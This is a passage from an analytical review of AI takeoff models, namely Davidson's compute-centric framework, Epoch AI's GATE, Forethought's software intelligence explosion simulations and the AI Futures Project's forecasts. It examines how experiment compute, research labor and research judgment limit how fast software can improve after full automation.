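| α = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 | 5 months | 1 month |

With an experiment limit, the first doubling after AGI still takes much less than two years, but having 10,000 times as many AGIs shortens that time only by a factor of five to eight. The number of AGIs the world could run, which varies enormously with the training requirement, therefore matters much less.

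The difference grows over the following months. Suppose there are 100 million AGIs, r is Davidson's 1.25, and hardware is frozen. If research needs only labor, each doubling is shorter than the last, and software efficiency heads toward infinity within about three and a half months. With the values in the second row, doublings get longer, and software is about eight times as efficient after a year as at the start. With those in the third row, it is less than four times as efficient. Four orders of magnitude separate AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks from AGI, and an eightfold gain is less than one. Software alone might still produce superintelligence within a year, but only if a small gain in effective compute were enough.

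Davidson's model does let hardware improve, however. In his random simulations, the amount of computation a dollar buys was doubling about every four months by the last year before full automation. More physical compute would raise the maximum research speed. But a better chip design adds physical compute only after factories have made the chips, whereas new software can run on existing chips immediately.

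The *Takeoff speeds report* claims that if software progress kept accelerating, AI could improve by many orders of magnitude in the months after AGI without waiting for new chips. This argument holds if research needs only labor, but it is weaker if research also needs experiments, because the model measures those in physical compute, which requires new chips to expand.

Davidson listed expensive experiments and the need to repeat months-long training runs among the reasons such fast progress "isn't guaranteed", but he still expected superintelligence within a year. This was his judgment about how much those obstacles would matter, and he reported no simulation comparing the outcome with and without an experiment limit.

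### What changed after 2023

When Davidson made these forecasts, he thought AGI was unlikely before 2030, as he wrote in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He also used a deliberately cautious estimate of recent software progress. Most measurements in particular fields showed efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he assumed two and a half years for AGI. He noted that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer and shorten the takeoff.

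By 2025, Eth and Davidson used a figure of about six months. The main obstacles they saw to a software intelligence explosion were limited experiment compute and the length of training runs, both of which Davidson had included in his 2023 list of reasons for doubt.

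## Research inputs and automation limits in Epoch's GATE model

In March 2025 Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a simulation of the world economy that anyone can run online. *GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation* (2025) sets out its equations. Integrated assessment models, which climate economists also use, combine a technical process with the economy that funds it and responds to it.

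GATE takes from Davidson's model the idea that effective training compute determines which tasks AI can do. Unlike Davidson's model, it measures research in dollars. It therefore needs no assumption about how well researchers can make up for scarce experiments, but it is also of little use for studying that question.

### From investment to automated work

In GATE, an imaginary planner divides each year's world output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. The planner chooses these shares to maximize the value people get from consumption over time.

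In GATE, spending on chips and research increases effective compute. Better software improves every chip in use, while better hardware designs improve only the chips bought afterwards. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised this distinction and said he knew of no earlier economic model that made it.

The planner then splits effective compute between training and inference. By default, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start of 2025, when the largest training run is 5 × 10^25 operations, and all tasks once the largest run reaches 10^36.5 operations. Over roughly the last six orders of magnitude before that point, each tenfold increase in training compute automates another 15% of tasks. Running a model for longer can substitute for some training. At the default settings, 100,000 times as much inference has the same effect as about 300 times as much training.

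GATE uses the compute set aside for inference to run "digital workers", which do the automated tasks alongside people. Their work raises output, which gives the planner more to spend on chips and research the following year.

### Research measured in dollars

Software efficiency S follows the growth equation from earlier, with one more term:

(1/S) × dS/dt = θ × S^(−β) × I^λ × Λ(S)

The equation for hardware efficiency, meaning the computation that a dollar's worth of chips performs in a year, has the same form with its own constants. Here I is annual spending on research. The new term Λ (capital lambda) slows progress as the technology nears its limit:

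Λ(S) = log(S_max/S) / log(S_max/S_0)

S_0 is the starting efficiency and S_max is the highest achievable. The default limit for software is 10,000 times today's efficiency, so Λ is 1 at the start, 0.75 after a tenfold improvement and 0.5 after a hundredfold one. Epoch AI calls the limit highly speculative in the model's documentation.

| Default setting | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending at the start | $5 billion a year | $100 billion a year |
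| Growth in efficiency at the start | 70% a year | 27.5% a year |
| Returns to research, r | 1.25 | 5.2 |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Largest possible improvement | 10,000-fold | 100,000-fold |

Epoch AI gets its low λ by multiplying 0.4, which Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish's programmers, by 0.35, because research labor grows more slowly than research budgets. In the documentation, Epoch AI attributes the slower growth to "price effects", which presumably means that some of the extra money goes into higher pay.

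The two documents give different values for β. The paper divides the original 0.4 by 1.25 and gets 0.32. The documentation applies the ratio of 1.25 to the reduced λ of 0.14, which implies a β of about 0.11. After a tenfold improvement in software, keeping growth at its original rate would take about 50 times the original spending with the documentation's value and about 1,500 times with the paper's.

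GATE does not represent experiment compute as a separate quantity. The planner can use chips only for training and for running digital workers. The cost of a laboratory's experiments could count as research spending, but it would not reduce the chips available for those two uses. The default research budget of $5 billion does not include experiment costs, because Epoch AI calculated the budget as 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each. OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on compute for training and research in 2024.

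AI labor doesn't enter GATE's research equations directly either. If software improved until an AI researcher cost a tenth as much to run, a dollar of research spending would still buy the same amount of research. AI workers speed up AI research only by making the world richer, which gives the planner more to spend on research.

The *GATE* paper defends measuring research in dollars as a simplification that avoids tracking human and AI labor separately. It suggests that users who expect human researchers to remain a bottleneck can lower λ. It also argues that total spending becomes a better measure as AI takes over research. This last argument seems backwards to me if research labor is getting cheaper, because spending then understates how much research gets done.

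### An extra dollar of software research

If the planner raises the initial software research budget by 1%, or $50 million, for one year, the money has to come out of consumption or one of the other investments.

With λ at 0.14, 1% more spending makes research 0.14% faster. This raises software growth from 70% to about 70.1% a year, so after a year software is about 0.1% more efficient than it would otherwise have been. The gain applies to every existing chip, so effective compute is higher by the same percentage.

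At list price, the same $50 million would buy chips equal to about 0.5% of the starting stock. But GATE makes rapid expansion expensive, because chip factories take years to build. If the world were already doubling its stock of chips that year, additional chips would cost 27 times the list price. The $50 million would then add only about 0.02%, and software research would be the better investment.

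At first, the extra effective compute doesn't automate any new tasks, because the largest training run is still too small. The extra compute can only run more digital workers on the 10% of tasks that AI can already do. Later, a training run 0.1% larger would automate about another 0.007% of all tasks. Output rises slightly in either case, and the planner can put part of the gain back into research. The better software also makes the next improvement a little harder to find.

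This feedback is weak because research speed rises much more slowly than spending. Doubling the speed of software research requires about 140 times as much spending. Even if the planner spent all of world output on it, $110 trillion a year, software research would be only about four times as fast as at the start.

### Unautomated tasks limit output

The bottleneck GATE models in detail is in the economy. A CES function with a default ρ of −0.65 combines all the tasks that people and digital workers do, so a shortage of work on some tasks limits the value of all the others, which economists call a Baumol effect. As in Davidson's model, this ρ is unrelated to experiments.

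The table shows the most that output could rise with unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks, before any new buildings or machinery are added. Each figure is a multiple of output in an economy with no automation.

| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers do not move to other tasks | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 45 |

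This limit rises as AI learns to do more tasks and disappears once it can do all of them, whereas a limit from experiment compute would remain.

Changing ρ in GATE therefore affects AI research only through the size of the economy. Lowering ρ reduces the output from partial automation, which leaves less money for research, but each dollar spent on research is as productive as before.

### Growth results and optional settings

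Epoch AI's *GATE: Modeling the trajectory of AI and automation* (2025), the post that announced the model, reports as its main result that automation raises economic growth to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Within two decades, the model's world accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks, even with modest returns to research.

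Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth picks up well before full automation. It can exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, and it passes 30% a year once AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks. Growth usually still accelerated a lot when they made tasks much harder to substitute for one another.

With GATE's default settings, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output, and the economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that growth rate extremely unlikely. They suggest several reasons why the model's investment is so far above the real figure, but could not identify the main one.

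Epoch AI built three optional settings to make the model more cautious:

- The research wedge makes the planner undervalue research, as companies do when competitors share the benefits of their discoveries.
- Investor uncertainty makes the planner unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do.
- Labor frictions stop people whose tasks AI has taken over from moving to other tasks.

Potlogea and Ho set the wedge to 10 and had investors see a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. The wedge alone barely changed investment in 2025. Adding the investors' uncertainty lowered it from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three settings on, growth was 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and still passed 30% around full automation.

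The wedge would have a limited effect on software progress even if it cut research spending by 90%, because with λ at 0.14, research would still run at 72% of its speed without the cut.

Users can also change how expensive it is to expand the chip supply quickly. At the default setting, doubling the world's stock of chips within a year costs 10 times the list price. Epoch AI considers multiples from about 4 to 24 plausible. Golub thought the paper should do more to justify these costs. He also doubted that a constant ρ could describe how people and AI work together over decades in which AI changes so much.

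Epoch AI says the results depend most on how much compute full automation requires, how gradually automation arrives before that point, and the returns to hardware and software research. It presents these results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as forecasts of its own. The paper's list of omissions includes shortages of training data, competition between companies, and technological progress outside AI. The model also lets AI replace people in physical work without robots, which probably makes automation look too easy.

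### Software progress on fixed hardware

Potlogea and Ho say that a software intelligence explosion, as people usually describe it, is not possible in GATE. Software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year. GATE's equations imply that a hundredfold improvement in one year would need research spending of more than 30 times today's world output, even if ideas never got harder to find.

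That result depends on how GATE models research funding. Suppose AI can already do every task, the stocks of chips and ordinary capital are fixed, and software becomes ten times as efficient. The same chips can then run ten times as many digital workers, and output rises about 4.5-fold. Software research spending rises by the same factor if its share of output stays the same, but research becomes only 1.23 times as fast, which is too little to offset the harder problems.

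The outcome changes if the extra AI workers do the research. The last two rows of the table use the paper's starting values for research labor, a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32. The table leaves out the limit on software efficiency, which would lower every figure.

| How research responds to a tenfold gain in software | Software growth rate afterwards, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Spending rises with output, β from the paper | 0.59 |
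| Spending rises with output, β from the documentation | 0.95 |
| Ten times the AI researchers, no need for experiments | 1.20 |
| Ten times the AI researchers, fixed experiment compute (α = 0.5, ρ = 0) | 0.76 |

Software progress speeds up in only one of the four cases, where AI researchers multiply and need no experiments. That case uses the same estimates of λ and β that lead to a slowdown in GATE. GATE's research equation includes neither experiments nor AI researchers, so its slowdown is not evidence that experiments would hold back AI researchers.

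GATE is also a poor guide to the period when such an explosion would be most likely. Its one-year time steps are too coarse to follow software that doubles every few weeks. Training in the model only serves to automate more of the tasks people do now, so the planner stops training new AI once all of them are automated. Epoch AI warns that the model probably makes poor predictions near and after full automation.

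## Forethought's models of a software intelligence explosion

Two papers from Forethought cover the period after AI takes over all AI research, which GATE is too coarse to follow. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson asked whether r would then be above 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, August 2025) simulated how fast and how far software would improve.

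Both papers account for a shortage of experiment compute by lowering some of their estimates, mainly those of r and the jump in research speed when full automation arrives. Neither sets a maximum research speed.

### Whether r exceeds 1

Eth and Davidson start from an Epoch AI estimate of r for computer vision, with a median of 1.4 and a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. This estimate covers only savings in training compute. Developers also improve models after training and make them run faster, which they think might double r. New abilities might double it again. Eth and Davidson settle on a range of about 1 to 4.

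Forethought then halved this range to about 0.5 to 2, because the data come from years when experiment compute was growing quickly. Each new scale of hardware may also have offered easy improvements that nobody could have found before. With frozen hardware, researchers get neither benefit. The middle of the range, on a logarithmic scale, falls from 2 to 1, the threshold above which progress accelerates, so the conclusion depends heavily on the size of this correction.

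Eth and Davidson still considered an explosion "at least decently likely". They expected AI researchers to catch errors before running an experiment, stop it once the result was clear, and learn more from small tests. They pointed out that OpenAI had predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. In their example, software takes a month to double when full automation arrives. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. They think leading AI systems may now improve by a similar amount each year from software and hardware together. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and the fifth takes less than five days.

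### What a constant r assumes about compute

Eth and Davidson's r does not depend on the number of AI researchers. In a CES function with fixed compute, this holds only if ρ = 0, which is the Cobb-Douglas case. Davidson and Houlden make the assumption explicit by combining labor and experiment compute in a Cobb-Douglas function.

Their central values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. The ratio λ/β is then 2.4, but they define r as λ(1−α)/β, which is 1.2. Because this r already allows for the weight on compute, progress accelerates whenever it is above 1. (In their own equations, α is the weight on labor. Here it remains the weight on compute.)

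Compute still matters when ρ is 0. With these values, doubling the number of AI researchers makes research 1.23 times as fast, compared with 1.52 times if research needed only labor. The compute term in the equation never changes, so setting ρ to 0 doesn't assume that experiments come to need less compute. But it does assume that each further doubling of researchers makes research another 23% faster, even if a million researchers share one chip.

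The evidence for an elasticity of exactly 1 is weak. In one version of their analysis, Whitfill and Wu estimated that compute and labor are strong substitutes. In another, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they estimated an elasticity near 0.

### The jump when full automation arrives

Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Research labor is then 900 times its previous level. They assume the company gets no more chips and never pauses to check safety or legal risks.

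They collected several estimates of how much faster software would improve than it did in 2020–2024:

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Asking five AI researchers for the total effect | 10 |
| Asking them about each source of speed-up separately | 28 |
| Asking researchers how much less compute would slow them down | 21 |
| AI 2027's analysis of an AI that matches top human coders | 5 |
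| AI 2027's analysis of a stronger AI researcher | 417 |
| Cobb-Douglas function | 15 |

In the Cobb-Douglas calculation, thinking 30 times as fast makes research 5.5 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up research by a factor of only 2.8, because they duplicate some of each other's work.

Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. They went below most of the estimates, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

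Davidson and Houlden's median initial speed-up already reflects much of the compute limit. The survey answers take into account how researchers think scarce chips would hold them back, and AI 2027's analysis explicitly allows for compute bottlenecks. With the same labor and the same penalty for duplication, a CES function with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2 gives a speed-up of 7.5, very close to their median. That function has a maximum speed-up of 32, so research could speed up by only another factor of 4.3. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts from nearly the same speed-up but has no maximum.

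At the low end of the range, 900 times the labor only doubles the pace of progress. Research would then probably already be close to a limit set by compute, and adding more AI researchers should achieve very little. But Davidson and Houlden draw the initial speed-up and r independently, so some of their simulations combine a speed-up of 2 with an r above 3. These values are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that compute constrains research severely at first but only mildly afterwards.

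### How r reaches 1.2 and then declines

Davidson and Houlden get their median r by adjusting the computer vision estimate in steps:

| Reason for the adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after training | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
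| Returns worsen as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

In the simulation, software "doubles" when it improves by as much as running twice as many copies of the company's AI would achieve. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling training efficiency is worth two such doublings, based on estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. With only the two adjustments for fixed hardware, r would have been about 0.6, and progress would have slowed from the start. The case for acceleration therefore depends on how much a more capable AI researcher is worth compared with more copies of the old one.

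*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) identifies a related weakness. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently its models run, but the existing estimates of r measure how efficiently developers train them. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are the same for both.

The reduction from 4 to 3 also looks small. In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, r should fall by half if experiment compute grew as fast as the number of researchers in the past, and by more if it grew faster. Davidson and Houlden defend a smaller cut by arguing that the most valuable experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies can't run many more such experiments than before.

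To account for the fixed scale of hardware, Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16. This ratio comes from two estimates of how quickly efficiency in image recognition doubled: every 9 months in Epoch AI's analysis, and every 16 months in OpenAI's, which held accuracy fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured progress in AI may come from a few changes that work best at large scale. It adds that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, which would bias r in the opposite direction.

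Davidson and Houlden's final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. They use a log-uniform distribution over this range, which gives about a 58% chance that r starts above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also reports estimates above and below 1, with very large uncertainty.

### How far software can improve

Davidson and Houlden lower r by the same amount after each doubling, until it reaches 0 at the point where software can't get any better. They guess that this point is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that can automate all AI research.

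Forethought estimates the first part of that distance by comparing AI with people. It assumes that developers train this AI with 10^28 operations. A human brain might perform 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over 30 years of learning. AI would therefore need to become about 10,000 times as efficient to match a person's learning efficiency, and Forethought uses a range of 100 to 1 million times.

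Forethought's researchers add another four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning. For example, they think AI could gain a factor of at least 3 to 10 by studying relevant material all day. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300. They also consider learning methods that a brain couldn't physically use. Their separate guesses add up to as much as 14 orders of magnitude, but they lowered the maximum to 10 because some of the gains may overlap.

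Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden convert 6 to 16 orders of magnitude into 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, objected that the paper was more technical than its evidence justified, and used this estimate as the main example. Davidson and Houlden themselves call the number of orders of magnitude a massive uncertainty and say that their estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

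They also acknowledge that returns might worsen long before software gets near this limit if large gains require massive experiments.

### One run of the simulation

The remaining parameter, p, measures how much faster research goes when the number of AI researchers doubles. It equals λ(1−α). Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.15 to 0.6 for p, with a median of 0.3, and say they know of no good evidence on the value of λ.

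They assume that software has recently doubled every 3 months. Dividing this by the initial speed-up gives the length of the first doubling. After each doubling, the simulation updates two numbers:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

next r = current r − (starting r ÷ number of doublings to the limit)

With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes 11.4 days. The median distance to the limit is 11 years of combined software and hardware progress, which equals 88 software doublings. Each year equals 8 doublings because software accounts for half of recent progress in the model.

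With r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, the multiplier after the first doubling is 2^(−0.05), or 0.966. The second doubling therefore takes 11.0 days, and r falls by 1.2/88 to 1.19. Repeating these steps gives the following path:

| Doubling | r | Days it takes | Total days elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 | 11 |
| 2nd | 1.19 | 11.0 | 22 |
| 3rd | 1.17 | 10.7 | 33 |
| 10th | 1.08 | 9.0 | 100 |
| 16th | 0.995 | 8.6 | 152 |
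| 24th | 0.89 | 9.4 | 224 |
| 35th | 0.74 | 15.8 | 356 |

Progress accelerates only mildly and for five months. By the 16th doubling, r has fallen below 1, and later doublings take longer. The company still makes three years' worth of progress in a little over seven months and about 4.4 years' worth in the first year.

To illustrate these units, Davidson and Houlden note that about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

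### Probabilities and what drives them

Davidson and Houlden repeated the calculation with randomly drawn parameters. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion will compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten.

The next table compares Forethought's unrounded results with a simpler calculation, in which software keeps improving at its initial pace and never gets near its limits. To fit three years of total progress into one year, software must improve at six times its recent speed. In Forethought's distribution, the initial speed-up has about a 60% chance of being above six.

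| Progress and time | Davidson and Houlden | Constant pace after the initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years or more within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years or more within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The headline figure of 60% therefore depends little on whether progress accelerates after full automation. The range for the initial speed-up, which Davidson and Houlden chose largely by judgment, alone gives almost the same figure. Acceleration matters much more for the four-month results, and the 12% in the last row depends entirely on it.

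Changing one parameter at a time shows a similar pattern. The next table gives the years of total progress in the first year when the other parameters stay at their medians. With every parameter at its median, the result is 4.4 years.

| Parameter | Low value | Years of progress | High value | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 1.1 | 32 | 6.7 |
| r | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 11 |
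| Years of progress to the limit | 6 | 3.4 | 16 | 5.2 |
| p | 0.15 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

The initial speed-up and r matter most. The distance to the limit has a modest effect at the median r, but it becomes decisive when r is high because software can then reach the limit within the year. For example, if the limit is only six years' worth of progress away, software cannot make ten years of progress.

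Davidson and Houlden also tested two variations of their model. In one, the company has to spend some of its software gains on shortening training runs so that it can train new generations of AI quickly enough. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. They report that their broad conclusions hold in both.

Forethought's researchers estimate very roughly that their model gives a 20% chance of faster progress than AI 2027's median forecast, in which AI makes the equivalent of about six years of progress in eight months.

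### What a ceiling would change

The upper bound of 32 applies only to the initial speed-up, so research can later go faster. With r at 3.6 and the other parameters at their medians, software in the model eventually doubles in less than 20 minutes, about 7,000 times as fast as it has recently.

An explicit ceiling makes the largest difference in these fast cases. The next table keeps the initial speed-up of 8, β and the decline in returns the same, but replaces the Cobb-Douglas function with one that has a ceiling (α = 0.5, ρ = −0.2).

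| Starting r | Years of progress in the first year, ρ = 0 | Same, ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| 3.6 | 11 | 3.6 |

With r at its median, the first doubling still takes 11.4 days, but the second takes 12.3 instead of 11.0, and progress slows from then on. With r at 3.6, progress accelerates for about the first eight doublings but never reaches ten times its recent pace.

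A ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would therefore reduce the chance of three years of progress in one year, and would reduce the chance of ten years of progress much more. Ten years in one requires software to average 20 times its recent pace, which is hard to sustain when the maximum is 32 times and improvements get harder to find. If better software also made experiments need less compute, the ceiling would rise and the results would fall between the two columns.

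### Revisions and criticism in 2026

In a later version of their paper, Davidson and Houlden write r as r_cog, short for "cognitive", which makes it clearer that the parameter measures returns to research labor with compute held fixed. The ranges and probabilities are the same as in the 2025 version.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, criticizes this family of models for treating improvement as continuous, which makes it too easy for software to reach infinity in a finite time. In practice, AI has to produce an improvement before the improved AI can work on the next one. If each cycle takes at least some minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time. Ord expects training times to stop falling at some point.

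Davidson and Houlden's limit on software already rules out infinite growth, but Ord's argument also casts doubt on the 20-minute doublings. Waiting for a training run or an experiment to finish can slow progress even when a company has plenty of chips.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues have since extended the analysis beyond software in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They combine feedback between different areas of research with feedback from the economy, where higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if task automation advances fast enough.

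## Coding labor, research judgment and compute in the AI Futures models

Forethought's simulation counts a smarter AI researcher as the equivalent of several ordinary ones. The forecasts behind AI 2027 separately treat research taste, or research judgment, which is the ability to choose good experiments and learn the right lessons from them. Better judgment makes each experiment more useful, even if compute limits how many a company can run.

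### From milestones to research speed

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long AI would take to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. They assumed that the coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing. For each step, they guessed how long people alone would need on fixed hardware and how much faster software research would go with AI's help.

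| Milestone | Research speed (people alone = 1) | Years people alone need to reach the next milestone | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does all the coding in AI research | 5 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human researcher at everything | 25 | 19 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 | 0.16 |
| Superintelligence: far better than the best people at every cognitive task | 2,000 | | |

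The first three milestones also require 30 times as many AI systems as the company has human researchers, each working 30 times as fast as the best person. The 4-year figure in the first row leaves out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

The 19 years come from an assumption about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that 10 years of human research lead to AI that matches a company's median researcher, and that 5 more lead to AI that matches its best. Going from median to best therefore multiplies cumulative research by 1.5. They assumed that each further gap of the same size multiplies it by 1.5 again, and they defined the superintelligent researcher as two such gaps above the best human. Reaching that level takes about 34 years of cumulative research, 19 more than the 15 needed to match the best human.

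Research that takes 19 years at human speed would take nine months at 25 times that speed and four weeks at 250 times. The speed rises from 25 to 250 times during this step, so the step takes between three and four months.

With every step at its median, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, about a year after the superhuman coder. The 80% range runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Much of the speed in the median case comes from the last two multipliers. If limited compute kept research at 25 times human speed, getting from the superhuman researcher to superintelligence would take about four and a half years instead of about half a year.

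### How the forecast allows for limited compute

*My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a common objection to this kind of forecast, which is that finding better algorithms takes compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast has no separate quantity for experiment compute, but they accounted for it by lowering the multipliers.

They guessed that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100-fold. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next, so Kokotajlo and Lifland asked how a company could use nearly free coding to get more from the same chips:

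- It could give all its chips to the most urgent project for a while, because the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished (1.5 to 3 times as fast).
- It could use smaller experiments, and favor research that needs less compute (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could catch bugs before a run and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could test more things in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5 times).
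- Copies of one AI would share its blind spots, which would slow research slightly (0.8 to 1 times).

Together, these guesses make research 5.8 times as fast, which they rounded down to 5.

For the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland started from a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that a tenth of the compute would slow their work to 60% of its current speed. They lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. People who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own time, so research would go 30 × 22%, or about 7 times, as fast.

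They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, then reduced the product for lack of diversity, which gave 26. A second method, based on the five interviews that Davidson and Houlden also used, gave 24. A third gave 417, which Davidson and Houlden list among their estimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought 417 was too high and settled on 25.

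The increase from 25 to 250 comes from better judgment alone, because the number and speed of the AI researchers stay the same. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected hardware limits to cause sharply diminishing returns without better judgment. They thought judgment could eventually become at least 1,000 times better than the best people's, mainly because they saw no sign of diminishing returns among top human researchers.

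### The survey of eight researchers

The evidence for the value of judgment came from a small survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked each friend to compare two imaginary versions of the friend's company, one where everyone was as good as its best researcher and one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before they saw the answers.

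A real company already employs some of its best people, so making everyone match them would improve results by less than a factor of 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed the gain would be half as large on a logarithmic scale, which gives the 2.5 above. For judgment without engineering skill, the median gain from replacing median researchers with the best was 3.25.

Eight answers are too few to estimate the median precisely. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, a 93% confidence interval for the median would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. But they were friends of the forecasters, and they had to imagine two companies that nobody has observed.

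The forecast then magnifies any error in the 3.25 figure. A superintelligent researcher is two gaps above the best person, so Kokotajlo and Lifland squared 3.25 to get roughly 10, and multiplied 25 by 10 to get 250. If the true figure were 2, the same method would give 100, and if it were 5, it would give 625. Squaring also assumes that improvements in judgment remain equally valuable beyond the human range, which the survey didn't ask about.

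### The equations of the AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, replaced the forecast with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation that explicitly includes experiment compute. The model also predicts when AI will automate coding, and it lets the company's compute grow during takeoff. Its median date for a superhuman coder was three to five years later than that of the AI 2027 timelines model. Adding experiment compute accounted for about one of those years.

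The model first calculates coding labor. It divides coding into many tasks and combines them with a CES function that has a ρ of −2, so a shortage of labor on any task limits the gains from adding labor to the others. If AI supplied unlimited labor for half the tasks and people moved to the rest, coding labor would rise 2.8-fold. With 90% of the tasks automated this way, the increase would be 32-fold.

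A second CES function combines coding labor L with experiment compute K to give X, the rate at which the company gets through experiments:

X = [α(K^0.65)^ρ + (1−α)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 give each input diminishing returns. Quadrupling the number of coders has the same effect as doubling the speed of the original coders. The median ρ is −0.155, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.87. As in the earlier examples, K and L equal 1 today.

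Research judgment T then multiplies the result, and research effort takes the place of research input in the growth equation:

Research effort = T × X

(1/S) × dS/dt = θ × S^(−β) × T × X

Better software raises effective compute, which improves AI's coding and research judgment, and these speed up software progress. At first, AI replaces only the researchers with the worst judgment, so the company's average judgment rises slowly. It rises much faster once AI has better judgment than all the researchers. The model assumes that someone at the 99.9th percentile of researchers has 3.7 times the judgment of the median researcher.

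Because research judgment (T) is outside the CES function, scarce compute limits the number of experiments but not how much the company learns from each. Doubling judgment therefore doubles the maximum research speed. In Forethought's research note on compute bottlenecks, by contrast, smarter AI can't raise the maximum.

### How the modelers chose the parameters

Nobody can observe ρ or α directly, so the modelers estimated how research would respond to extreme changes in one input and chose parameters to match. A reader's summary in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the December post, lists estimates of how much research would slow down with a tenth of the experiment compute and how fast it would go with unlimited coding labor. The 90% range for the second estimate was 2 to 201 times today's speed.

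On a logarithmic scale, the middle of that range is about 20. With a ρ of −0.155, a maximum of 20 implies an α of about 0.63. Cutting compute to a tenth would then slow research to 37% of its current speed, close to the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed in April.

This agreement isn't independent evidence, because the same people made both guesses. They based the December values on judgments about human researchers, but the model applies those values to a company with vastly more coding labor than any existing company.

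METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, describes a Cobb-Douglas function as similar to the AI Futures Project's assumption about labor and compute. This is a good approximation for moderate changes. If coders worked ten times as fast, research would become 2.1 times as fast with the project's CES function and 2.4 times as fast with a Cobb-Douglas function that had the same weights. Unlike the Cobb-Douglas function, the CES function limits how much research can speed up, however fast the coders work.

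### Unlimited coding labor, then better judgment

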